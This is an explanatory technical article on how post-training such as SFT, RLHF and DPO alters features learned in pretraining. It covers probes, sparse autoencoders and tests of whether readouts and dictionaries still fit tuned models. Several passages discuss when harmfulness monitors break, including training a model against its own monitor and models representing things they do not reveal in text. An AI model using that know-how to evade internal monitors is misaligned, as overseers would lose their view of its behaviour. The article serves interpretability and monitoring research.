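# How much fine-tuning and RLHF change the features a language model learned in pretraining

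## Features, readouts and post-training

A large language model is trained in two phases. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text, and produces a base model. Post-training covers everything afterwards: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. It produces a tuned model, also called a chat model if it is meant for dialogue. The base model already represents many properties of the text it reads, such as its sentiment or whether it describes something dangerous, and researchers can detect some of these from the numbers inside the network. How much does post-training change those representations, and does a measurement that worked before it still work afterwards?

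In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire started with two open chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct edited to remove its refusals. They ran answers from BeaverTails, a dataset that labels answers as harmful or safe, through each model. At layer 19 they fitted a readout, a fixed linear function that turns the model's internal activations into one score, here for whether the answer is harmful. On held-out answers, a random harmful answer scored higher than a random safe one 87% of the time in both models (an AUROC of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance). They then trained the models further to make them less harmful, without changing the readout. Anyone who wants to keep using the readout as a monitor needs to know whether its score still means the same thing after this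 training.

A lower average score after training would not settle this, because the model may simply be writing fewer harmful answers. Fel and colleagues therefore put the same 1,000 held-out answers through each trained model. The text and the function both stay fixed, so any change in the scores comes from the activations. (Their starting models had already been through post-training once. The question takes the same form when the starting point is a base model.)

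Whether a readout still works after further training depends heavily on whether its score is part of the training objective. Ordinary fine-tuning does not include this score, but a developer can add it to the loss or reward, so that the model trains against its monitor. A readout that still works after ordinary fine-tuning can fail under this kind of training, because changing the score now directly improves the objective.

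### The residual stream and features as directions

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps one running vector for each token, called the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as a shared communication channel. The token's embedding goes in first, and then every attention head and every MLP (a small feed-forward network inside each layer) reads from the stream, computes something and adds its output back. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) writes the step from one layer to the next as a plain sum:

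xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP works on each position separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, so a vector that layer 5 adds is still present at layer 19 unless a layer in between cancels it. Researchers therefore usually apply readouts to the stream, and "layer 19" refers to its vector x₁₉, a list of a few thousand numbers.

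A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a representation linear if each feature has its own direction in activation space, so that

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where dᵢ is the direction for feature i and fᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. A model can store more features than x has dimensions, which goes by the name of superposition: the directions are only nearly perpendicular, and few features are active at once. The price is interference, since reading along one direction also picks up a little of the others.

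*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates linear representation, the claim that a model stores features as directions, from linear accessibility, the claim that a linear function can read them back out. A monitor depends on linear accessibility.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circle in which models arrange the days of the week. The weak version is safe but hard to refute, and whether a feature counts as linear can depend on how researchers define it. In a small model trained on Othello games, linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy when they classified stones as black or white, but 99% when they classified them as "my stone" or "your stone". Lee and colleagues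 conclude that a claim of linearity makes sense only for a given model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset. On this strict view, a tuned model is a new model, so a claim of linearity about the base model has to be tested again after tuning.

### Two ways to fit a linear readout

Both of the usual methods start from activations on texts with the concept and texts without it. The difference of means subtracts one average from the other:

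v = (mean of x over harmful answers) − (mean of x over safe answers)

and the score of a new text is the inner product v·x. A trained probe is typically a logistic regression. It searches for weights w and an offset b such that σ(w·x + b), where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, comes out near 1 on harmful answers and near 0 on safe ones.

The difference of means and a probe can give quite different directions. Suppose activations have two coordinates, (c + n, n), where c is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one, and n is an unrelated feature, say formality, that takes the values −2, 0 and 2 equally often. Formality averages out, so the difference of means is (1, 0). Its score is c + n, which ranks the harmful answer higher in only 6 of the 9 possible pairings, an AUROC of 0.67. A probe will find the direction (1, −1), whose score is c + n − n = c, and its AUROC is 1.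 The second coordinate carries no information about harm on its own, but the probe uses it to subtract formality from the first.

If further training makes the second coordinate always zero, the probe's score becomes c + n and its AUROC falls to 0.67, although the model encodes harm exactly as before. The difference of means keeps the same AUROC.

Real cases are messier, but the logic Fel and colleagues give still applies. A difference of means estimates the direction along which activations change with the concept, whereas a probe may choose another direction because it detects the concept better. However, the difference of means also picks up other systematic differences between the two sets of examples. If the harmful examples are also longer than the safe ones, the estimated direction v will partly reflect length.

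After further training, one can apply the original readout unchanged or fit a new one, called the refitted readout, to the model's new activations at the same layer. If the original fails and the refitted one works, the concept is still linearly readable at that layer, but the original readout no longer matches how it is represented. This is one of several ways a representation can change.

### Sparse autoencoders

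A probe needs labels, so it finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a whole dictionary of directions without labels, by rebuilding each activation from a few of them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, introduced the TopK version that much later work uses. For an activation x:

encoder: z = TopK(E(x − b))

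decoder: x̂ = Dz + b

loss: L = ‖x − x̂‖²

The matrix E computes one number for each dictionary entry, called a latent. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The columns of D are the latents' directions, b is a learned offset, and training adjusts E, D and b to bring the reconstruction x̂ close to x. Earlier SAEs got sparsity from a penalty on the size of z, which also shrinks activations that should stay large. TopK instead sets the number of active latents directly.

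A small example dictionary has b = 0, k = 1 and three latents in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and E is D with rows and columns swapped. For x = (3, 4.5) the encoder computes 3, 4.5 and 5.4. Only the third value, the largest, is kept, so x̂ = 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32), and the loss is 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09. If the same token produced x = (5, 0.5) after tuning, the encoder would compute 5, 0.5 and 3.4. The first latent would fire instead, and the dictionary would still fit rather well, with a loss of 0.25.

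Real dictionaries are far larger. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) uses 65,536 latents with k = 100, and Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced those activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. A latent is an estimate of a feature, and the dictionary is not a full inventory of what the model represents.

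### What each stage of post-training optimises

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates the overall effect of post-training with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then goes on to produce unrelated fragments of web text about gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model from the same family, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

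Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises the same next-token loss as pretraining, −log π(next token | text so far), where π is the model's probability. But SFT trains on prompts with good answers and computes the loss only on the answer's tokens. It also uses a lower peak learning rate, which Lambert gives for the OLMo 2 models as 1 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with comparisons. Annotators see two answers to a prompt q and choose the better one, y⁺, over the worse, y⁻. A reward model r learns to predict the choice through

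P(y⁺ preferred) = σ(r(q, y⁺) − r(q, y⁻))

The language model then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning maximises

average r(q, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy from after SFT, and the KL divergence is the average of log π(y | q) − log π₀(y | q) over answers generated by the current model. If the model gives an answer probability 0.2 where the reference gave it 0.05, the log ratio is log 4 ≈ 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the penalty subtracts about 0.14 from that answer's reward. The penalty is needed because the reward model is a proxy for what people want, and optimising it without the penalty produces bad answers that score well.

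The KL penalty compares output probabilities, not activations, so it discourages changes to features only to the extent that they change those probabilities.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains on the stored pairs with the loss

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | q) / π₀(y⁺ | q)] − β log[π(y⁻ | q) / π₀(y⁻ | q)] )

which falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, each measured against the reference. Only the gap counts. In practice both probabilities often go down, with the rejected answer going down further.

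Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem matches or the code passes its tests. This is harder to game, and many training runs for reasoning models have removed the KL penalty to let the model explore; Lambert lists Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1 as examples. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, against 2.8 million for pretraining its base model, and reinforcement learning's share of compute has risen since. Some 2026 recipes train separate specialist models with heavy reinforcement learning and then distil them into one; DeepSeek V4 used more than ten. "Post-training" can therefore mean light fine-tuning on a few thousand examples or a very large training run, and there is no good reason to expect both to have the same effect on features.

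### Re-weighting or building

One position is that post-training mostly re-weights what pretraining built. Its best-known form is the superficial alignment hypothesis, on which a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and alignment teaches it which format to use with users. The mathematics of RLHF lends this some support. The policy that exactly maximises the objective with the KL penalty is

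π*(y | q) ∝ π₀(y | q) · exp(r(q, y) / β)

which is literally the reference model's distribution with new weights. But the weights can be enormous. With β = 0.1, an answer whose reward is higher by 1 gains a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, over its rival. An answer that the reference model practically never gave can become the normal one, and it seems a matter of taste whether to call that re-weighting.

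The opposite position is that post-training builds something new. Lambert argues that the superficial alignment hypothesis is wrong, and that even the more generous view, that post-training draws out abilities latent in the base model, probably holds only for lighter training recipes. Undefined terms are part of the trouble. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that "knowledge" and "capabilities" were never defined, so critics could choose which version of the hypothesis to refute. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes asking whether training makes already accessible behaviours more likely or expands the set of behaviours the model can reach. This distinction does not match the one between SFT and reinforcement learning, because SFT on good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour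 it would never have produced by itself, and reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty may only amplify behaviour that was already there.

All of this concerns behaviour, which isn't enough to show how a model's internals changed. A model could behave in new ways by recombining old features, or give the same answers using new ones. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether tuning creates new features or repurposes old ones. Galichin and colleagues contrast work that looks for new features, for example with crosscoders (dictionaries trained on two models at once), with work in which tuning repurposes old ones, and they side with repurposing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) note in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many studies have suggested repurposing, but that conclusive evidence is still missing. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026)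 ask in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* whether reinforcement learning can create novel features, and which existing ones it strengthens or suppresses.

Neither position determines what happens to the harmfulness readout. Even if post-training only re-weights existing features, the old harm feature could also start to fire on polite refusals that mention a weapon, which would change what the score means. And post-training could add a hundred new features with little effect on v·x, if their directions are all nearly perpendicular to v.

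Post-training may also leave a representation unchanged while later layers use it differently. *Represented but misread* (2026) proposes a test for this: if it happens, a probe from the base model should still work on the tokens of the text but do worse at the position where the model forms its answer. The same probe on the same tuned model could therefore give different results on the text and on the final token.

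## What counts as a change in a representation

In the earlier sum x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, each feature has a strength fᵢ and a direction dᵢ, and later layers turn x into an output s(x). Post-training can change any of these. A feature may fire more or less strongly on the texts where it was already active, or it may fire on different texts. Its direction may rotate, and features may appear or disappear. Later layers may also use a feature differently, so that s changes while x stays the same.

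Papers use the word "drift" for several of these changes. Galichin and colleagues use it for a change in when and how strongly existing features activate, while Fel and colleagues use it for a concept that moves to a new direction. The difference matters because a measure that detects one kind of change can miss another completely.

### Strength and inputs

The simplest way to detect a change in strength is to run the same texts through both models, encode the activations with one fixed dictionary and compare each latent's average value. Du and colleagues do this for a reinforcement learning run and define the drift of a latent as

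Δ = (its mean activation at the last checkpoint) − (its mean activation in the base model)

They also track the firing rate, the share of texts on which the latent is active. If a latent doubles in strength wherever it was already active, its mean changes but its firing rate does not. AUROC can also miss this kind of change, because doubling a readout's score on every text, harmful or safe, leaves the ranking of the texts unchanged.

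A mean can also hide a change in which inputs activate a latent. Suppose a latent has value 4 on recipes and 0 on poems, and after tuning it has 0 on recipes and 4 on poems. If there are as many recipes as poems, the mean and the firing rate stay the same. *From Weights to Features* (2026), which deals with training a model on a sequence of tasks, instead averages the size of the change, so opposite changes don't cancel. That average is 4 here, but it would also be 4 if the latent had gone from 4 to 8 on every text, so this measure doesn't distinguish a change in how strongly the latent activates from a change in which inputs activate it.

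Galichin and colleagues compare which latents are active. On each token they compute an intersection ratio:

IR = (latents active in both models) / (latents active in either model)

Galichin and colleagues use dictionaries that activate 100 latents per token, so if 50 are the same in both models, the ratio of shared latents to all latents active in either model is 50/150 = 0.33. The ratio does not change if the same latents activate more strongly. A low ratio could also mean that the dictionary describes the chat model badly and selects its latents more or less arbitrarily. They therefore check whether the chat model's activation is closer to the dictionary's reconstruction of it than to the base model's activation on the same token.

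There are two reasons to read the ratio with some care. First, it covers only tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which are the 13–17% of tokens whose activations changed most. Second, a TopK encoder keeps exactly k latents, so if two latents at the cut-off have values 0.50 and 0.49, a tiny change in x can switch which one is kept.

A measure that misses a change of inputs is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the share of the activations' variance that a dictionary fails to rebuild. A dictionary can rebuild the tuned model's activations well with quite different latents from the ones it used on the base model. Refusal in Gemma-2-2B gives a concrete case of different latents firing. Galichin and colleagues ranked latents by how much more they fired on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model,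 and the two top-64 lists had only 5 latents in common. (The base model has no chat template, so the prompts differed slightly, and some of the gap may come from that.)

### Rotation

To detect a rotation, one can compute the difference of means on the same labelled texts in both models and take the angle θ between the old vector v₀ and the new one v₁:

cos θ = v₀·v₁ / (‖v₀‖ ‖v₁‖)

A fixed dictionary makes the rotation of one feature look like changes in two. Suppose the dictionary has latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the base model represents harm with strength 5 along (1, 0), so the latents have values 5 and 0. If tuning rotates that direction by 50° toward (0, 1) without changing its strength, the values become 3.2 and 3.8. The first feature appears to have weakened, and the second appears to have started firing on harmful text.

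*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) argues that when the dictionary is frozen, any change in the latents must come from the model. That is right, but it doesn't establish which kind of change occurred. The paper also measures drift in the raw activations. It finds the main directions in which fine-tuning moved them, then uses the dictionary to see which latents those movements disturb.

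Adapting the dictionary to the new model doesn't settle the matter either. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, explain why with a simplified, linear dictionary. Its k directions are perpendicular and form the columns of a matrix W, and it rebuilds x as WWᵀx. Now rotate the directions among themselves, so that W′ = WQ for some rotation Q. Then

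W′W′ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

and the reconstruction is exactly the same. Reconstruction error therefore depends on the subspace that the directions span, and not on the individual directions inside it. A linear probe that uses all k coordinates can undo the rotation, so its accuracy does not change either. A probe that uses only one or two coordinates may do much worse, because information that sat in one latent is now spread over several.

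Gupte and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia-160M, a small model that they trained for five generations, each on text generated by the one before. As a control, they trained a second copy for just as long on real text, because any further training changes a model somewhat. The original dictionary fitted the later generations increasingly poorly. Fine-tuning it on each generation largely restored reconstruction, so most of the reconstruction loss came from the dictionary being out of date. Probes on all the latents recovered as well, but probes on the best one, two or five latents stayed worse than in the control. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, the results varied by layer. The algebra also applies to normal post-training, but the size of the effect may not carry over, because training on a model's own output is much harsher (Pythia's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, ended at 2.13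 times the control's).

### Appearance and disappearance

A dictionary trained only on the base model has no latent for a new feature, so the feature's direction ends up in the reconstruction error or spread over old latents. Training a second dictionary on the tuned model doesn't help much by itself. As Du and colleagues point out, the numbering of latents is arbitrary, so latent 512 in one dictionary doesn't correspond to latent 512 in the other.

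The usual solution is to train one dictionary on both models. Du and colleagues pool the activations of the base model and all later checkpoints and train a single SAE on them. A latent that is inactive in the base model and active later may represent a new feature, but an old feature that has rotated far enough could also get its own latent. A crosscoder can in principle handle this better, because it gives each latent a separate direction in each model.

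It is harder to establish that a feature has disappeared. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, erased about 80% of semantic concepts, judged by the overlap between the dictionary features before and after. But the same fine-tuning pushed the dictionary's FVU above 1, meaning its reconstructions were worse than a vector of zeros. When a dictionary fits that badly, a latent may stop firing because the concept is gone or because it has moved somewhere the dictionary doesn't describe. The paper also found that an L2 penalty limited how far the representation moved overall but didn't control which features changed, so a small total movement is weak evidence that the features survived.

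The original readout's AUROC can fall to chance on the tuned model whether the feature was rotated or erased, so that drop alone doesn't show that the feature disappeared. Better evidence would be that new readouts, both linear and nonlinear, also do no better than chance on the tuned model. Even that result would cover only the layer and kinds of readout tested.

### Use by later layers

A readout at layer 19 depends only on the activations at that layer, so it misses any change in how later layers use them. To detect such a change, one has to look at the output, commonly by measuring the sensitivity ∇s(x)·v, which is how much the output s changes per unit of movement along the concept direction v. Suppose tuning leaves the layer 19 activations (x₁, x₂) unchanged but changes what the later layers compute from s = x₁ + x₂ to s = x₂. The sensitivity to v = (1, 0) then drops from 1 to 0, while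 every readout at layer 19 gives the same scores as before.

In an example from vision, Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds on top of DINOv2, a vision model that they kept frozen. In the training images every waterbird was over water and every landbird over land, so the background predicted the label perfectly. They then penalised the classifier's sensitivity to the background direction. With a linear classifier, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose above 95%. The background stayed exactly as readable as before, because training didn't change the activations. Similarly, after a language model is tuned, harmfulness might still be perfectly readable from its activations but have much less influence on whether the model refuses.

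### Whether the original readout still works

All five changes are separate from the practical question of whether the old readout is still useful. Two dimensions are enough to show this. Let harmful answers have activations centred on (1, 0) and safe answers on (−1, 0), with independent noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. The difference of means is v = (2, 0) and the readout is w = (1, 0). For a random harmful answer and a random safe one, the gap between their scores has mean w·v = 2 and standard deviation √2, because the two variances add. The AUROC is the probability that this gap is positive:

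AUROC = Φ(w·v / √2) = Φ(2/√2) = 0.92

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold halfway between the two groups, at 0, catches Φ(1) = 84% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of safe ones.

Below are four things training could do to these activations. In cases A to C, the two groups stay centred around the origin. With equal noise in every direction, the best refitted readout points along the new difference of means and has an AUROC of Φ(‖v‖/√2).

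| Case | New difference of means | Turn | Original readout | Refitted readout | Harmful answers caught at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (2, 0) | – | 0.92 | 0.92 | 84% |
| A | (2, 2.38) | 50° | 0.92 | 0.99 | 84% |
| B | (0.4, 1.96) | 78° | 0.61 | 0.92 | 58% |
| C | (0.4, 0) | 0° | 0.61 | 0.61 | 58% |
| D | (2, 0), with every activation shifted by −2 along w | 0° | 0.92 | 0.92 | 16% |

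In case A, the direction rotates by a large angle but the readout works as well as before, because training has added a second component to the concept and left the part that the readout uses unchanged. Someone who looked only at the angle might discard a monitor that still works. Fel and colleagues, for example, measured a rotation of about 50° in a model whose original probe still worked.

Cases B and C look identical to anyone who has only the original readout, since its AUROC is 0.61 in both. But in B the concept is as easy to detect as it ever was, along a different direction. In C the direction hasn't turned at all. The gap between the groups has shrunk to a fifth while the noise has stayed the same, so refitting gains nothing. (If the noise had shrunk by the same factor, the AUROC would still be 0.92.)

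Case D is easy to overlook because the direction, the gap and the ranking are all unchanged, so neither the angle nor the AUROC shows a difference. But a monitor with a fixed threshold now catches 16% of harmful answers instead of 84%. Lowering the threshold by 2 would fully restore the monitor's performance.

### A concept's direction and its best detector

In the example, the best detector pointed along the difference of means because the noise was equal in every direction. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the best detector points in a different direction from the difference of means, as it did when formality interfered with harm.

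The standard account comes from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish an activation pattern, which describes how a signal shows up in the measurements, from an extraction filter, the set of weights that recovers the signal from them. For a single concept with pattern v and best linear filter w,

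w ∝ Σ⁻¹v and v ∝ Σw

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the measurements. The two vectors agree if the measurements vary equally in all directions, and in general not otherwise. The difference of means is a pattern. A trained probe is a filter.

A linear classifier can put more weight on an uninformative channel than on an informative one. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated, and the best linear classifier puts twice as much weight on the second channel as on the first. They warn that a surgeon who uses a classifier's weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) makes the stronger claim that the distractor, meaning whatever varies for unrelated reasons, largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights.

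In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of estimating a concept's direction in image classifiers, the difference of means and a trained linear classifier. They inserted artificial concepts, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and measured each concept's true direction by comparing the same image with and without it. Across all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the difference of means was closer to the true direction, although the linear classifier was better at separating the images.

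This affects how to measure rotation. Suppose that in the earlier two-dimensional example the difference of means stays at (2, 0), but training introduces a correlation of 0.8 between the noise in the two coordinates. The concept's direction has not moved, and the original readout still has an AUROC of 0.92. But the best filter is now proportional to (1, −0.8), a turn of 39°, and has an AUROC of 0.99. Comparing a probe fitted before training with one fitted after would therefore wrongly suggest that the concept had rotated.

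The old readout can also remain the best linear detector after the concept's direction has turned, as it has by 50° in case A. This happens if the noise has variance 1 in the first coordinate and 2 in the second, with a covariance of 1.19, because Σ⁻¹v is then proportional to (1, 0). So the angle between two differences of means is the better estimate of how far a concept has moved, but determining whether a detector still works requires a test on labelled data.

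Fel and colleagues note that an SAE's encoder acts as a filter and its decoder directions are patterns. A study of rotation should compare decoder directions.

### Five levels of monitoring

If the original readout fails, it still matters what one would have to do to get the concept back. Fel and colleagues define five levels, ordered by how much of the original monitor may change:

1. Reuse the original linear readout unchanged.
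2. Fit a new linear readout at the same layer.
3. Fit a nonlinear readout at the same layer.
4. Read from a different layer of the same model.
5. Use a different model to evaluate the input or output.

Case A passes at level 1. Case B fails at level 1 but passes at level 2. Case D passes at level 1 if judged by AUROC, but the deployed alarm would miss five out of six harmful answers. A test of level 1 should therefore also report detections at the old threshold.

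Level 3 covers concepts that no linear readout can find. Suppose that half of the harmful answers now sit around (0, 3) and half around (0, −3), with the safe answers around (0, 0) and unit noise as before. The difference between the harmful and safe means is zero, and every linear readout has an AUROC of 0.5. A readout that uses the absolute value of the second coordinate has an AUROC of 0.97. Fel and colleagues saw a similar result in DINOv2. After they applied an erasure method that equalises the class means at one layer, a nonlinear probe could still detect the background at that layer. Linear probes worked again within two layers, so level 4 succeeded too. The layers in between can compute products of their inputs, which turns a nonlinear code back into a linear one.

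Levels 2 to 4 all require running labelled examples through the trained model. This is easy for harmful text, because the label depends only on the text, so old examples can be reused. It is much harder for something like deception, where the right label depends on what the model represents as true, which training may have changed.

Level 5 avoids the problem of changed activations. For example, one could run the tuned model's answers through a frozen copy of the base model and apply the original readout there. The readout then works on the same kind of activations as before, and changes inside the tuned model can affect it only through the text. But this also means the readout can't detect anything the tuned model represents but doesn't reveal in its text.

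## Whether a dictionary of pretrained features still fits the tuned model

If post-training mostly re-weights the features learned in pretraining, a dictionary of the base model's features should also describe the tuned model. The usual test is to train an SAE on the base model, freeze it, and use it to reconstruct the tuned model's activations at the same layer. A second SAE, trained on the tuned model, serves as the comparison, because a poor result could otherwise mean only that the layer is hard to reconstruct with any dictionary.

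Two scores are common. One is the share of variance that the SAE explains, which is 1 minus the FVU. The other, called loss recovered, looks at the model's predictions. Researchers replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, let the later layers run as usual, and compute

loss recovered = (L₀ − L′) / (L₀ − L)

where L is the model's normal next-token loss, L′ is its loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ is its loss when every activation at that layer is set to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that is no better than zeros scores 0%.

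### Early results on Mistral, Qwen and Gemma

In 2024, interpretability researchers ran this test on three pairs of base and chat models, using text from the Pile, a public pretraining dataset. The table shows the results for each chat model at a middle layer, excluding a few outlier tokens.

| Chat model | SAE trained on | Active latents per token | Normal loss | Loss with reconstruction | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
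|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | base model | 126 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | chat model | 101 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | base model | 18 | 2.99 | 3.23 | 97.64% | 59.2% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | chat model | 27 | 2.99 | 3.42 | 95.75% | 76.1% |
| Gemma 2B IT (version 1) | base model | 219 | 3.13 | 10.12 | 25.32% | −1,499% |
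| Gemma 2B IT (version 1) | chat model | 60 | 3.13 | 3.19 | 99.40% | 79.1% |

On Mistral, the base SAE recovered almost as much of the loss as the native one, but it explained 8 percentage points less of the variance. On Qwen, the base SAE recovered more of the loss than the native one but explained 17 points less of the variance.

Part of the variance gap could come from activation thresholds that no longer suit the tuned model, even if the dictionary contains all the right directions. These SAEs don't fix the number of active latents, and on Qwen the base SAE activated only 18 per token, while the native one activated 27. A dictionary that uses fewer latents usually reconstructs less of the model's activations.

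The outliers are about 0.2% of tokens, mostly the marker that begins a text and some newlines. Their activations have much larger norms than usual, and the base SAE can't reconstruct them. With the outliers included, its explained variance fell to 32% on Mistral and −160% on Qwen, where the SAE did worse than always guessing the average activation.

A small amount of fine-tuning repaired the base SAE for both models. On Mistral, the researchers fine-tuned it on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, compared with 800 million for training an SAE from scratch. Its explained variance rose from 32.2% to 65.4%, close to the native SAE's 69.4%. Most of that gain probably comes from the outliers, since the base SAE already explained 60.9% of the variance without them before fine-tuning. On ordinary tokens, fine-tuning seems to have closed about half of the gap with the native SAE.

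Gemma is the clear failure. With the base SAE's reconstruction, the chat model's loss rose from 3.13 to 10.12. The researchers' explanation was that post-training had moved this model's weights unusually far from the base model's. This is plausible, though it rests on one model. Similar tests on models tuned for a single domain point the same way. A version of Mistral-7B tuned for mathematics had activations with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the base model's, and the base SAE still worked reasonably well. For a version of Gemma 2B tuned for Python the similarity was only 0.67, and the SAE did much worse. (The Gemma version had also been through chat tuning first.)

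But the failure on Gemma isn't evidence of new features either. An explained variance of −1,499% means the reconstruction error was about 16 times the variance of the activations. A handful of missing features could not produce an error that large, but a large constant shift of all activations could, as in case D of the earlier table, where every feature kept its direction and strength.

### Gemma 2 and current practice

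SAEs transferred much better from base to chat models in the second generation of Gemma. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released a large set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 base models and a few trained on the chat version of the 9B model. The chat model wrote 1,024 answers, and the paper then used both kinds of SAE to rebuild its activations on those answers. The base SAEs raised the loss by almost as little as the chat SAEs did. The gap in unexplained variance (FVU) was larger. Rescaling the chat model's activations to the length of the base model's didn't help.

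Lieberum and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning might re-weight old features and also add some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. This would explain why the two scores differ, because missing the new features would raise the FVU but barely affect the loss. If so, the experiment supports both the view that fine-tuning repurposes old features and the view that it adds new ones, so "SAEs transfer" would be an incomplete summary.

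They also found that replacing activations with the base SAE's reconstruction sometimes lowered the chat model's loss on the user's prompt. They explain that post-training doesn't train the model to predict what users write, so the model won't necessarily predict that text well. The reconstruction might also pull the activations back towards those of the base model, which did learn to predict such text. If so, the loss improves because the dictionary drops something that tuning added.

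For the smaller Gemma 2 2B, *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) reports that an SAE trained on the base model adds 0.863 to the base model's loss and 0.886 to the chat model's. The SAE transfers in the sense that the added loss is about the same on both models, but that loss is large. An increase of 0.863 multiplies perplexity by e^0.863, or about 2.4.

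Many researchers now take transfer for granted. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) applies the Gemma Scope base SAEs directly to the 9B chat model and cites the earlier results as confirmation that the SAEs transfer faithfully, although the FVU results support only a weaker claim. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) are more careful in *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's newer release. They start each chat SAE from the matching base SAE and fine-tune it on conversations in which the Gemma 3 chat models wrote the answers. They say this typically doesn't require replacing a large fraction of the latents.

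### Six model pairs at three depths

Galichin and colleagues ran the broadest version of the test. It covered the base and chat versions of six models (Gemma-2 2B and 9B, Llama-3.2 3B, Llama-3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B) at roughly 35%, 55% and 75% of each model's depth. The base SAEs were trained on 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a pretraining dataset.

A chat model differs from its base in both its weights and the text it usually processes. To separate their effects, Galichin and colleagues changed one at a time. Moving the base model from SlimPajama to real chat conversations raised the base SAEs' fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by about 5%. Switching to the chat model on the same conversations added another 2–3%. Most of the 7–8% total therefore comes from the text and would occur without any tuning. The base SAEs were about 9% worse than native SAEs trained on chat data. The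 Qwen models showed almost no degradation, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

The 9% figure is hard to interpret. The native SAEs were trained on only 0.5 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the base SAEs, and the gap might have been wider with more training. But they were trained on chat text, which alone gives them an advantage. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained on text from a single domain explained 15–20% more variance than the Gemma Scope SAEs on the same Gemma 2 models. A 9% gap could therefore arise even if tuning had not changed the model. The 2–3% step is the cleaner estimate of tuning's effect.

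Why does the base SAE fit so well? The simplest answer would be that the two models' activations are nearly the same. Galichin and colleagues argue that this is incomplete. From 10 million tokens of identical text, they took only the 13–17% whose activations had changed most and computed an explained ratio:

ER = ‖x_chat − SAE(x_chat)‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

with both squared distances averaged over tokens. The ratio lay between 0.3 and 0.7 in all six pairs, and anything below 1 means that the reconstruction is the closer of the two. So the base dictionary does capture much of what is different about the chat model on these tokens, and the similarity of the two models can't be the full explanation.

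A ratio below 1 is fairly easy to achieve, however, because any good general-purpose compression of the activations would produce one. For example, two activations of length 1 with a cosine of 0.7 have a squared distance of 2 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.6. A dictionary that leaves a fifth of the squared length unexplained then has a ratio of 0.2/0.6 = 0.33, whatever its latents stand for.

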